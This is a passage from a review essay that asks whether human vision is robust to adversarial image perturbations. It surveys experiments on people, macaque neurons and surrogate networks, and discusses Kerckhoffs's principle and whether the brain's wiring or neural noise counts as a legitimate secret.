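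Repeated failures to meet the challenge would therefore be weaker evidence of robustness than repeated failures against a network whose gradients the attackers had used. Wichmann and Geirhos are careful to write that only networks are "known" to be vulnerable, yet they infer from this that people and networks process images differently, and conclude that adversarial examples are not a problem for people. The inference is reasonable if it rests on people recognising the same pictures that networks get wrong. But it does not follow from the lack of known adversarial examples for people, because attackers have had far better means of finding them for networks.

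### An existence proof with a condition

Researchers could infer that machines could recognise objects before anyone had built one that did, because brains recognise objects. Elsayed and colleagues applied this reasoning conditionally to robustness. If researchers knew conclusively that the brain could resist a certain class of adversarial examples, this would prove that a similar mechanism is possible in machines. If they knew that the brain could be fooled, they should perhaps stop trying to make models robust and instead design systems that stay secure even when they contain fragile models. Borji dropped the condition and called human vision the existing proof that a system can combine robustness with good general performance.

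The condition matters because robustness is harder to observe than recognition. A person who names a cat in a picture has shown that a brain can recognise that cat. Showing that the brain is robust around the same picture would require establishing that none of the picture's countless altered versions causes an error. The proof also covers only the kinds of perturbations that people resist. If people resist only those designed for present-day networks, the proof shows only that some system can resist perturbations designed for a very different one.

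Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations designed against networks influenced people who saw the pictures for about 70 milliseconds, but generally did not fool people with unlimited time. The networks were feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through them in one direction only. The brain also has lateral connections, which link cells at the same stage of processing, and top-down connections, which carry signals from later stages back to earlier ones. These may have little time to act when a picture disappears almost at once. The researchers offered two possible explanations. People with enough time may use these connections to become fundamentally more robust. Alternatively, they may remain highly vulnerable, but perturbations designed on feed-forward networks may not transfer to a brain that is using these connections.

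Both explanations predict Elsayed and colleagues' result. The second resembles the case of the picture-cleaning defence from the NIPS competition, which worked only while attackers ignored the cleaning network. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would need surrogates that imitate the brain's extra connections. If perturbations designed on those surrogates fooled people who had unlimited time, that would be evidence against the first explanation. If the perturbations failed, that would support the first explanation only to the extent that the surrogates imitated the brain well.

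### Who decides the right answer?

These claims can be tested only if someone can tell when a person is wrong. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defined an adversarial perturbation as one that changes a classifier's label but not the true label. It noted that the function defining the true labels therefore has no adversarial perturbations. If that function is human judgement, people are perfectly robust by definition. The definition in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) has the same consequence, because it excludes any perturbation that changes the reference classifier's answer. For this reason, Elsayed and colleagues warned against defining adversarial examples as departures from human judgement. They also rejected the requirement that a perturbation be imperceptible, since changing a person's answer means changing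 what the person perceives.

Researchers have used at least three standards to decide whether a classifier's answer to an altered picture is an error. They compared that answer with the classifier's answer to the original picture, with the true label of the original, or with the true label of the altered picture. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares the three standards. They usually give the same result when the change is tiny and the classifier was right about the original, but they can give different results, as these invented cases show.

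| What the viewer is shown and answers | Against own earlier answer | Against original's label | Against altered picture's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas, slightly altered: "crocodile" | Error | Error | Error |
| Bananas, completely replaced by a crocodile: "crocodile" | Error | Error | Correct |
| Bananas, completely replaced by a crocodile: "banana" | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Plantains that the viewer had called bananas, slightly altered: "banana" | Correct | Error | Error |

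Judging answers by the label of the altered picture gives the most sensible verdicts, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually cannot do this because nobody has labelled the altered pictures. Most therefore use the original picture's label, as Wichmann and Geirhos do and Elsayed and colleagues did. People can be wrong by this standard, and a better-informed attacker might prove that they are, so the objection that human robustness is only obscurity fully applies.

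This standard becomes less reliable as the budget grows. Muthukumar and colleagues show this with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, blur and stronger colour can each change some of its pixel values by 240 levels out of 255 and leave it recognisable, but a different change of the same L-infinity size turns it into a picture of something else. People who then report the new object are not mistaken. A defender of human robustness could therefore explain away any successful attack by saying that it changed what the picture showed. Wichmann and Geirhos prevent this by fixing a very small budget in advance.

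Another option is to let people with plenty of time judge the answers of people in a hurry. Elsayed and colleagues relied on this to argue that their perturbations had not changed the true class. It works for hurried viewers, but it makes unhurried ones right by definition, so no attacker could refute the claim that they are robust, however much the attacker knew about the brain. This avoids the obscurity objection only by making the claim untestable. Elsayed and colleagues recognised that anyone hoping to fool people with unlimited time would need a better standard than human labels. Borji proposed letting experts or accurate physical measurements decide, but this helps only in part. Experts can catch the errors of ordinary viewers, but a perturbation that fooled the experts too would go unrecorded.

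One solution is to define the right answer by physical facts. A photograph of bananas has a right answer because there were bananas in front of the camera. Once someone edits the file, it no longer records a real scene, and Elsayed and colleagues considered it philosophically difficult to say what its true class is. An experimenter could instead paint a faint pattern on a real banana, which would remain a banana whatever anyone saw. Even unhurried viewers could then be wrong, and better-informed attackers might find ways to fool them. But a limit on changes to pixel values is hard to enforce this way, because the same paint changes the image by different amounts as the light and the viewing angle vary.

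### A task with an objective answer

Some tasks have a right answer that does not depend on anyone's perception. Elsayed and colleagues mention deciding whether a number is prime, and in Guan and Valiant's experiments the right answer was the word on the soundtrack. In Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), the task's rules determined what counted as an error. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. The first shape appeared in 90% of the 350 trials.

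Dezfouli and colleagues had no access to anyone's brain, so they trained a small neural network as a surrogate, using the responses of 770 people to shapes shown in random order. They then trained a second program to order the shapes so that the network would err as often as possible, without changing how many times each shape appeared. When 139 new people saw the shapes in the program's order, they made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order. The effect is modest, and the errors were lapses of attention or self-control, not failures to recognise an object. They were still clearly errors, because the correct response to each shape had not changed.

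Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of surrogate can matter, although the task had no right answer. People repeatedly chose between two squares in the hope of a reward, while a program assigned 25 rewards to each square in a way meant to steer them towards one. A program trained against a model of human choices led real people to pick the target square 70% of the time, and the model itself 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program against a standard learning formula. It led the model of human choices to pick the target only 58.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without steering. Researchers who had tried only this second program might have concluded that people were hard to manipulate.

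## What happened as attackers learned more about human vision?

Dezfouli and colleagues steered people's choices more successfully when their surrogate behaved more like people. Similarly, in object recognition, perturbations designed on ordinary networks hardly change what people report seeing, but those designed on surrogates that match the visual system more closely have changed most of their answers.

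### Random noise and ordinary networks

An attacker who knows nothing about vision can still add random noise to a picture. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) estimated in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that people still recognise objects under random perturbations with an L2 length of up to about 30, for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The prevailing assumption was that people were just as stable under any other perturbation of that length.

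Random noise is a very weak test of that assumption. The picture has 150,528 values, so it can change in 150,528 independent directions. Noise of length 30 is spread over all of them and typically moves the picture only 30/√150,528, or about 0.08, in any one direction. If the nearest picture that a person would get wrong lay 5 units away in one particular direction, the noise would usually cover less than 2% of that distance.

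A perturbation designed on an ordinary network at least has a direction chosen for its effect on some system that recognises objects. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments to test whether people could make sense of pictures that other researchers had made to fool networks, without human vision in mind. In one, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". They guessed which of two labels the network had chosen and were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In two other experiments people could choose from all 48 labels, and about nine in ten participants matched the network more often than chance would predict. One of these two experiments asked only what the picture showed and did not mention a machine.

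Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed these conclusions in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They argued that the agreement is weak and depends on the choice of pictures and the design of the experiment, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Zhou and Firestone's way of counting does make weak agreement look impressive. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures would match the network once on average, so a person who matched it twice was above chance. But the way of counting doesn't fully explain the overlap. In one of the 48-label experiments, the network's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the pictures, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

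We can learn little about robustness from either side's evidence. Most of the patterns were very different from any ordinary photograph, so they were not small perturbations of one. One experiment did use altered handwritten digits, and 89% of people picked the network's wrong answer more often than chance. But they had to choose a digit other than the one they first saw, so they were identifying the cause of the network's error rather than misreading the digit themselves.

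Gaziv and colleagues measured errors directly by designing perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and asking people to name the object in each picture. People's answers barely changed at any L2 budget up to 30, although a second ordinary ResNet-50, not used to design the perturbations, was much more sensitive to the same pictures. This supports the narrow claim that people withstand perturbations designed to fool ordinary networks.

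### Ten networks and a simulated retina

Elsayed and colleagues tried two ways to make perturbations that fool neural networks more likely to fool people too. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks, because one that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also put a simulated retina in front of the networks. It blurred the picture more towards the edges, based on measurements of macaque eyesight and the viewer's distance from the screen. This kept the attack from relying on fine detail that a viewer could not see.

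The 38 participants had to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, enough for people to notice. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. The flipped version was just as strong and had almost the same statistics, but no longer lined up with the object. It changed the answers of two held-out networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the unflipped attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

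People made more errors with the unflipped perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues, who reported the same data again in 2023, put the average difference between 4 and 9 percentage points. The effect was uneven, with lower accuracy for the unflipped version in 61 of 91 cases, where a case is one participant's results for one pair of categories.

The extra errors might mean only that the perturbation hid useful detail in the image. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a test in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. With a slightly larger budget of 40 levels, people chose the targeted answer more than half the time in all three image groups. Hiding the aeroplane would not produce that preference, so the perturbation must have carried some information about the target that people could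 use.

The brief display made the effect easier to detect, but it may not have been essential. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with about 50 new participants and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the unflipped perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. They accepted that some of the difference might arise because the unflipped perturbations covered the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. Flipping would uncover those parts, so the comparison with flipped perturbations cannot rule this out.

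It is also unclear how much the simulated retina helped. Elsayed and colleagues suspected it was important, mainly because one example picture looked less like the target without it. Veerabadran and colleagues used a similar layer in their later experiments but called it "not essential" because they could not detect a reliably strong benefit, which suggests that giving attackers more biological knowledge does not always improve the attack.

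### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues next looked for an effect from much smaller changes. They used six accurate networks and L-infinity limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255. Participants saw two altered copies of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both copies clearly showed the original object, so participants could not use it to choose between them, and even a slight influence from the perturbations could show up.

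They ran three versions of this task, with nearly 400 people in each, because each version had a different weakness. In the first, participants compared a cat picture altered to look more like a cat with one altered to look less like a cat. The question was easy to understand, but people might just have picked the sharper image. In the second, both copies had the same perturbation, except that one was flipped from left to right. This made the changes equally strong, but the unflipped copy looked more distorted. A further test suggested that people were not choosing on that basis.

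The third version answered both objections. One copy of a picture, such as an omelette, had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had one towards "truck". Some participants picked the more cat-like copy and others the more truck-like one, or the same person did both in separate blocks. People leaned towards the copy that the networks favoured for each question. If they had only been choosing the sharper or more distorted copy, the question would have made no difference.

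The average bias was between 3 and 5 percentage points in the first version and between 5 and 7 in the other two. It grew with the budget. At the smallest budget, people in the third version chose as the networks predicted 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not helped to design the pictures. Such a small bias was detectable only because 389 people made about 96 choices each.

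The effect in these experiments did not depend on anyone mistaking an omelette for a cat. Participants made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to categorize single pictures, even at a budget of 16. The results therefore show that human vision responds to some of the same subtle patterns as networks do, even when people inspect the pictures carefully, but not that those patterns can override people's recognition of the object.

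Some networks use self-attention to combine information from across the whole picture, while convolutional networks build it up from small neighbouring areas. Participants found the perturbations from self-attention networks more convincing. These perturbations also followed edges in the picture more closely, which suggests that patterns along edges matter. The architecture of convolutional networks seems more like the brain's, so an attacker who chose a surrogate by architecture might have picked the worse one. The finding fits Wichmann and Geirhos's argument that shape guides human recognition, but it shows that changes to shape can be subtle.

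### A model of 22 neurons

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, built their surrogate from recordings of 22 neurons in one macaque as it viewed a few thousand pictures. The neurons were in a region of the inferior temporal cortex that responds strongly to faces. This cortex is the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. The researchers added a linear layer to the output of ResNet-101, another standard network, and fitted it to predict each neuron's response. On pictures left out of the fitting, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.70.

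They then altered photographs of human faces until the model predicted the responses that monkey faces produce. They called this a "gray box" attack because they knew something about the inside of the target.

A program was trained to tell neurons' responses to human faces from their responses to monkey faces. In the monkey that had supplied the recordings, it classified the responses to 32% of the most strongly altered human faces as responses to monkey faces, compared with 2.6% for unaltered human faces. The same altered pictures worked about as well on neurons in two other monkeys, at 35% and 38%, so the attack did not depend on a quirk of the first monkey.

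Two more monkeys had learned to sort human and monkey faces by touching a screen. After seeing each picture for one second, they classified the most strongly altered human faces as monkeys 56% and 46% of the time, but misclassified only 5% to 6% of unaltered faces. The alterations' success varied widely from picture to picture. Making monkey faces pass as human was harder, and one monkey misclassified only 22% of them. Yuan and colleagues also recruited people online to sort the altered human faces, showing each picture for one second. Seventy-three people completed the task, and the pictures misled people as well.

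As a control, the study included pictures made to fool ResNet-101 directly, without any information from neurons, with changes of the same size allowed. None of them produced monkey-like responses in the first animal. In the other controls, blending human and monkey faces succeeded 7% of the time and random noise 3%. Information from the 22 neurons seems to explain why the neuron-based attack worked better, but the comparison is imperfect because that attack matched a whole pattern of responses, while the ResNet-101 attack only changed a label. A cleaner control would match the pattern of responses in a model whose links to the neurons were scrambled.

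### Adversarially trained guides

Gaziv and colleagues relied on evidence that adversarially trained networks resemble the primate visual system more closely than ordinary networks do, not on measurements of the people they attacked or of any individual brain. Some of this evidence came from *Adversarially-trained artificial neurons are more robust than biological neurons* (2022), which describes a method for finding small changes to a picture that strongly affect individual sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. According to Gaziv and colleagues, adversarially trained networks could reliably predict which changes would work, and the recorded sites were unexpectedly sensitive to them. The researchers reasoned that if people were as sensitive as those networks, slight changes to ordinary pictures must cause errors in people that nobody had yet detected.

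The researchers compared perturbations designed using four versions of ResNet-50. One was the ordinary version, and the others had been trained to withstand perturbations with L2 lengths of up to 1, 3 or 10. An attack program changed the picture in small steps along each model's gradient and reduced the total change whenever it exceeded the budget.

The 119 participants saw each picture in the centre of their gaze for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards. They chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers used simple trials with a triangle or a circle to measure how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

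Perturbations of length 30 made with the guide trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of reports to a category other than the original. When the researchers chose a new category in advance, people reported it about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 11%, but the effect is larger than that comparison suggests, because people who can see a dog clearly rarely call it a crab. Perturbations made with the ordinary guide hardly changed people's reports and could not steer them towards a chosen category.

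The researchers checked several ways in which the result might have been special to their set-up:

- Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect did not depend on a very brief glimpse as the one in Elsayed and colleagues' main experiment may have.
- Photographs from the internet and social media worked almost as well as the standard collection, with people reporting the chosen category 55% of the time.
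- Blending the original with a real picture of the target category, within the same budget, left people's answers where they had been.

The guide adversarially trained at a budget of 3 was much more effective than the one trained at 1 and slightly more efficient than the one trained at 10, so a larger training budget was not always better. Changes had to be about twice as large for people to make errors at the same rate as a separately trained copy of the best guide. Either people are somewhat more robust than that network, or the perturbations suited the copy better. Gaziv and colleagues expected better surrogates to exist and did not claim to have found all the perturbations that would work.

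### How large were the changes?

The studies measured change in different ways, so their budgets need converting before anyone can compare them. If each of n pixel values changes by the same amount a, the L2 length of the change is

√(n × a²) = a√n

Spreading an L2 length of 30 evenly over a picture with 150,528 values changes each value by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 20 levels out of 255.

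The crocodile conjecture allows a change of no more than 0.01 per value. A perturbation that changes every value by 0.01 has an L2 length of 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9. A perturbation of length 30 must change at least one value by 0.077 or more, so it exceeds the limit.

The table converts each study's figures as if every picture had 150,528 values. The average in the third column is the square root of the mean squared change. For limits on individual values, the last two columns give the largest changes allowed, and the actual changes may have been smaller.

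| Test | Limit on the change | Largest average change per value, out of 255 | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile conjecture | 0.01 per value | 2.55 | 3.9 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | 2 levels per value | 2 | 3.0 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest budget | 16 levels per value | 16 | 24 |
| Yuan and colleagues, strongest attack | mean squared change of 100 | 10 | 15 |
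| Gaziv and colleagues, main result | L2 length of 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, main test | 32 levels per value | 32 | 49 |

Gaziv and colleagues' result refutes the assumption that people's reports are stable under every perturbation of length 30. It does not refute the crocodile conjecture, even though the viewing conditions met Wichmann and Geirhos's requirements, because the perturbations were nearly eight times as long as the conjecture allows. Even the best guide needed a budget of about 9, more than twice the allowed length, to induce the chosen category in more than 10% of reports.

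Only the smallest perturbation budget in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments falls within the limit. Perturbations this small can influence a choice between two nearly identical pictures, but a bias of two percentage points in choosing the more cat-like omelette is a much weaker effect than making someone see a crocodile in a picture of a banana.

A budget of 30 is small by another standard. The typical distance between two unrelated photographs in ImageNet is about 130, so the attack moved each picture less than a quarter of that distance. People who had said that human vision was robust to "small" changes without giving a number might reasonably disagree about whether this result refutes them.

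### Better knowledge or more meaningful changes?

Larger changes do not fully explain why later attackers succeeded. Elsayed and colleagues allowed the largest changes in the table and gave people less than a tenth of a second to look, but produced only a few extra errors. The tasks and pictures differed between studies, so comparisons within a study are more reliable. At an L2 length of 30, the adversarially trained guide changed most reports, while the ordinary guide changed very few. In Yuan and colleagues' study, using information from neurons raised the success rate from 0% to 32% with the same limit on the size of changes.

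A harder objection is that the successful perturbations might no longer be attacks in any meaningful sense. Adversarial training stops many faint patterns from affecting a network's classification, so changing that classification usually requires something more like a real feature of the target. If a perturbation adds a faint cat to a picture of a dog, a person who says "cat" may be describing the picture correctly. Veerabadran and colleagues raised a similar concern about Yuan and colleagues' faces, writing that the changes were not subtle and that an observer could make an educated guess about how other people would respond.

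Yuan and colleagues had partly tested whether visible features were enough. They noticed wider mouths and narrower noses in their successful pictures and made the same changes to human faces by hand in Photoshop. Only 1% of the edited faces produced monkey-like responses in the first animal's neurons, compared with 23% for the computed attack at a similar strength. The computed changes evidently included something that the researchers' description left out. Similarly, Gaziv and colleagues' blended pictures failed even though they contained real features of the target.

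Better knowledge and more meaningful changes are compatible explanations. An attack on people can succeed only by changing something that human vision uses, and such a change will often look meaningful to a person. The patterns that fool an ordinary network may be just as informative to that network as meaningful changes are to people. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a proposal that networks rely on features that help predict the label but that people hardly use. On this view, an attacker who learns more about human vision should produce changes that make more sense to people.

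The objection does affect whether the altered answers count as errors. About 90% of the reports in Gaziv and colleagues' main test were wrong according to the original photograph's label, but some may have correctly described the altered picture. Elsayed and colleagues could use unhurried viewers' answers as the standard, but Gaziv and colleagues could not, because their participants gave much the same answers after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 100. The experiment shows that a well-chosen change can move people between categories at a distance from the original image where random noise, blending and ordinary attacks cannot. It leaves open whether the change exploits a flaw in human vision or is just an efficient way to redraw the object.

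### Steering neurons with pictures

Experiments on individual neurons avoid the dispute over errors, because a neuron's response has no correct value. Researchers can test the surrogate directly by using it to predict how a change to a picture will affect the response and then checking the prediction.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) altered photographs to change neural activity in three macaques with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites, each containing several neurons, to roughly 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to alter a new set of photographs. On the second day, they showed the animals the original and altered versions.

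In one experiment they tried to raise the activity of one site at a time without changing six others. For the three sites they targeted, the average increases were 3.5, 3.8 and 5.4 standard deviations of the site's normal response. About four standard deviations cover almost the whole normal range. One site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, depending on the photograph, and averaged 514 for the altered photographs. The other sites usually changed very little. In a broader test with combinations of about ten sites, the intended effect was on average two and a half times the size of the side effects.

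The surrogate still consistently predicted stronger effects than the researchers measured. This may be partly due to fitting a model to a small sample of responses. The researchers simulated a monkey whose "neurons" came from the same network as the surrogate, so the surrogate had exactly the right structure. Even after fitting the surrogate with a set of pictures as large as ImageNet, they achieved only a fifth of the predicted precision. An attacker with the right theory of the brain could therefore still fall well short of a white-box attack.

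The researchers could barely see the alterations, and they did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different. They suggested that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to the same perception. A large change in a few neurons is therefore not evidence that the animal would misidentify the object.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. Both predicted about equally well how neurons in a macaque's face-selective areas responded to natural photographs. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in a series of 11 steps meant to raise or lower a neuron's activity by set amounts. For the five most reliable recording sites, the average correlation between the intended and actual levels was 0.855 with the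 adversarially trained network and 0.470 with the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained network tended to change the contours of faces, while the ordinary one changed textures such as hair and fur.

The group extended this work in *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and found stronger control with adversarially trained networks than with others. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reported this result in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and also found that such networks still often disagree with people about what a picture shows. Some networks that were bad at designing effective pictures could still predict which pictures designed by other networks would work.

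In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation for why a model that predicts brain responses well can still be a poor guide for designing pictures. Fine textures vary much less than coarse features across natural photographs, so a model can give texture far too much weight without making noticeable mistakes on them. The mistakes become noticeable when someone uses the model to design a picture.

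An invented neuron shows how large the problem can be. Suppose its response equals a coarse feature, s, which has a standard deviation of 10 across photographs. A texture feature, t, has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and varies independently, and the neuron ignores it. Two models predict the response:

model A: response = s
model B: response = s + 3t

Model B's unwanted term typically adds an error of only 0.3, so its predictions have a correlation of more than 0.999 with the real responses. An experimenter comparing the models on photographs would struggle to tell them apart. The experimenter could then use each model to find the direction of change that should raise the response most, and alter a picture by a total length of 10 in that direction. With model A, the whole change is in s, and the response rises by 10, as predicted. With model B, most of the change is in t. The model predicts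 a rise of about 32, but s, and therefore the response, rises by only 3.2.

An experimenter with only model B might conclude that the neuron was robust, when the attack had used most of its budget on a feature that doesn't affect the neuron. Attacks designed on ordinary networks may have failed to fool people for the same reason.

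## Is the brain's hidden wiring a legitimate secret or only obscurity?

Attackers have found better surrogates for human vision, but none has known the strengths of the connections in a viewer's brain. A defender of human robustness might reply that this secrecy is legitimate, because Kerckhoffs's principle lets a designer hide a key, and perhaps the brain's wiring is the key to human vision. This reply works only if the wiring is the kind of secret the principle allows.

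### Replacement and extraction

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but they expect the defender to justify it. Such a secret should generally be easy to replace, meaning that the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak, and non-extractable, meaning that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to a network's output. Suppose a network normally scores a picture 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", but the defended version gives 0.9 and 0.2. Anyone who knows roughly what the normal scores should be can subtract them from the defended scores and find that the vector is about +0.2 and −0.1. The defender can easily choose a new vector, but the attacker can find it just as quickly.

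The brain's wiring fails the test of replaceability. Someone who learns that an attacker has an accurate model of their visual system cannot swap that system for another. Learning changes the connections between neurons, but slowly, and nobody can choose a change that makes the attacker's model useless and preserves their own ability to recognise objects. A leaked model could therefore help attackers for the rest of that person's life.

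Extraction is harder to judge. A person who names a handwritten digit picks one of ten answers, which conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. One answer a second for 80 years would convey fewer than 10 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so nobody could work out all their strengths from behaviour alone.

The brain's wiring is a legitimate secret only if queries reveal nothing useful about it, and an attacker does not need the whole wiring diagram. Decrypting a message with an almost correct key produces nonsense if the cipher is a good modern one, but a model of vision that is only roughly right can already help an attacker, as the experiments with adversarially trained networks showed. Every answer that improves such a model therefore reveals a useful part of the secret.

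### A separate key for each person

No two people have the same wiring, so a defender could argue that each brain is a separate key. In Shannon's terms, the public system would be the whole range of human visual systems, and the attacker would know how common each one is but not which one the viewer has. If one brain's wiring leaked, everyone else would still be safe. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed a similar arrangement for machines, in which each self-driving car would have its own key.

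If individual differences protected people in this way, a picture designed without any knowledge of the viewer should usually fail. Neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Gaziv and colleagues fitted their surrogates to the people they tested. Yet Gaziv and colleagues still got the answer they wanted about 60% of the time. This average doesn't show whether some of the pictures fooled every viewer or nearly all of them fooled some viewers, but either way, an attacker who picked a viewer at random would succeed more often than not. Yuan and colleagues' pictures, designed with recordings from one monkey, also worked about as well on the neurons of two others. At these budgets, an attacker can succeed by exploiting only the weaknesses that brains share.

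At smaller budgets, each person might still have private weaknesses that experiments pooling many viewers could easily miss. A perturbation that always fooled one viewer in fifty and nobody else would raise the average error rate by only two percentage points. An attacker would need a model of one particular person to find that person's weaknesses.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They generated about 20,000 images of handwritten digits that were ambiguous to networks, such as a shape that one network classified as a 3 and another as a 7. They collected answers from 246 people and used them to adjust the networks. Training on everyone's answers improved predictions by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's roughly 500 answers added about 5 points on average and improved predictions for 241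 of the 246 people.

The researchers then recruited 18 people for a laboratory experiment and made images meant to get the two people in a pair to disagree, with one seeing a 3, for example, and the other a 5. The share of trials on which a pair split between the two intended digits was about 3% higher than with the images used to fit the models. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them was about 12% higher. A model of the average viewer can't predict which of two people will see the 3, so the second increase must come from differences between individuals, though these may include answering habits as well as perception.

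The experiment shows that a few hundred answers can reveal something about an individual's "key" that helps an attacker. Individual differences therefore also fail the test of non-extractability, although Wei and colleagues extracted only a little. The images were ambiguous from the start, so the experiment does not show that a personal model can make someone misread a clear digit.

### Noise in the brain

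Neurons do not respond exactly the same way each time a person sees the same picture. Unlike the wiring, this noise may be a legitimate secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to use fresh random values for each classification, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. Neural noise meets both of their conditions for a legitimate secret, because the brain constantly produces new noise and an attacker cannot predict the next noise exactly from earlier answers.

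A legitimate secret can still give little protection. Suppose a viewer answers "dog" whenever the evidence for a dog, plus some noise, is above zero, and "cat" otherwise. The noise follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If a photograph's evidence is 3, the viewer answers "cat" about once in 740 viewings. If an attacker finds a change that lowers the evidence to −2, the viewer answers "cat" about 98% of the time, even though the noise differs at every viewing.

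To find a change like this on a noisy network, an attacker draws N random values r₁, r₂, … from the known distribution and computes the average loss:

average loss ≈ [L(f(x′, r₁), y) + L(f(x′, r₂), y) + … + L(f(x′, r_N), y)] / N

The attacker then follows the gradient of this average. Effects that depend on one random value tend to cancel out, so the gradient favors changes that work for most values. According to Carlini and colleagues, even a huge number of possible random values may not protect the network much, because a picture that fools it for a moderate sample of them often fools it for the rest.

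An attacker could do the averaging on a surrogate with simulated noise, but averaging a real person's answers takes much longer. An experimenter needs about 2,500 answers for a shift from 50% to 52% to be two standard errors above chance. Veerabadran and colleagues collected about 37,000 answers in the experiment that found a shift of this size. Neural noise can therefore hide useful slopes from an attacker who relies on queries, much as gradient masking does, but it does little to stop an attacker who has a good surrogate.

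It is also doubtful whether noise makes a system robust at all. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared three random defences with versions that used the same random values every time. One defence adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern, but rotating three patterns worked as well as fresh noise. Most of the protection evidently came from the cleaning. The researchers traced the robustness of all three defences to something other than randomness.

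They also found that randomness helps an attacker who needs only one error and can keep trying. If a system gives the right answer with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At 98% accuracy, the chance of 50 right answers in a row is only about 36%. The calculation applies less neatly to people, who remember a picture they have just seen. An eventual error is also weak evidence about whether people are robust, because someone will misread even an unaltered picture if enough people look at it.

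### Knowledge and access

A better reply is that Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what attackers know, whereas attacking a brain is hard because they can't reach the neurons. A bank card's design can be public even though its key is stored in a chip that nobody can open without destroying it. Carlini and colleagues also distinguish what an attacker can do from what the attacker knows. They exclude attackers who alter a network's weights directly, and this isn't considered obscurity. Perhaps the skull limits what attackers can do in a similar way.

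To assess this reply, we need to separate three things that an attacker might have.

| What the attacker might have | What an evaluator should assume | Situation for human vision |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the general design of the visual system | The attacker has it | Researchers have part of it |
| Knowledge of the connection strengths in one brain | The attacker has it, unless the strengths qualify as a key | Nobody has it |
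| The ability to query or measure the brain | Whatever the threat model specifies | Queries are easy, but detailed measurements are very difficult |

The reply treats our ignorance of one brain as only an inability to measure it. But people keep most secrets by limiting access. The enemy couldn't read an army's code dictionary while an officer kept it locked up, and Kerckhoffs still wanted the army to prepare for its loss.

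One way to separate limits on an attacker's capability from limits on the attacker's knowledge is to imagine giving the attacker a complete map of the viewer's connections. The attacker would still have to keep within the perturbation budget and still could not send signals directly into the neurons, so these are limits on capability. The inability to measure the connections would no longer matter, because it protected the viewer only by keeping the attacker ignorant. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies to it.

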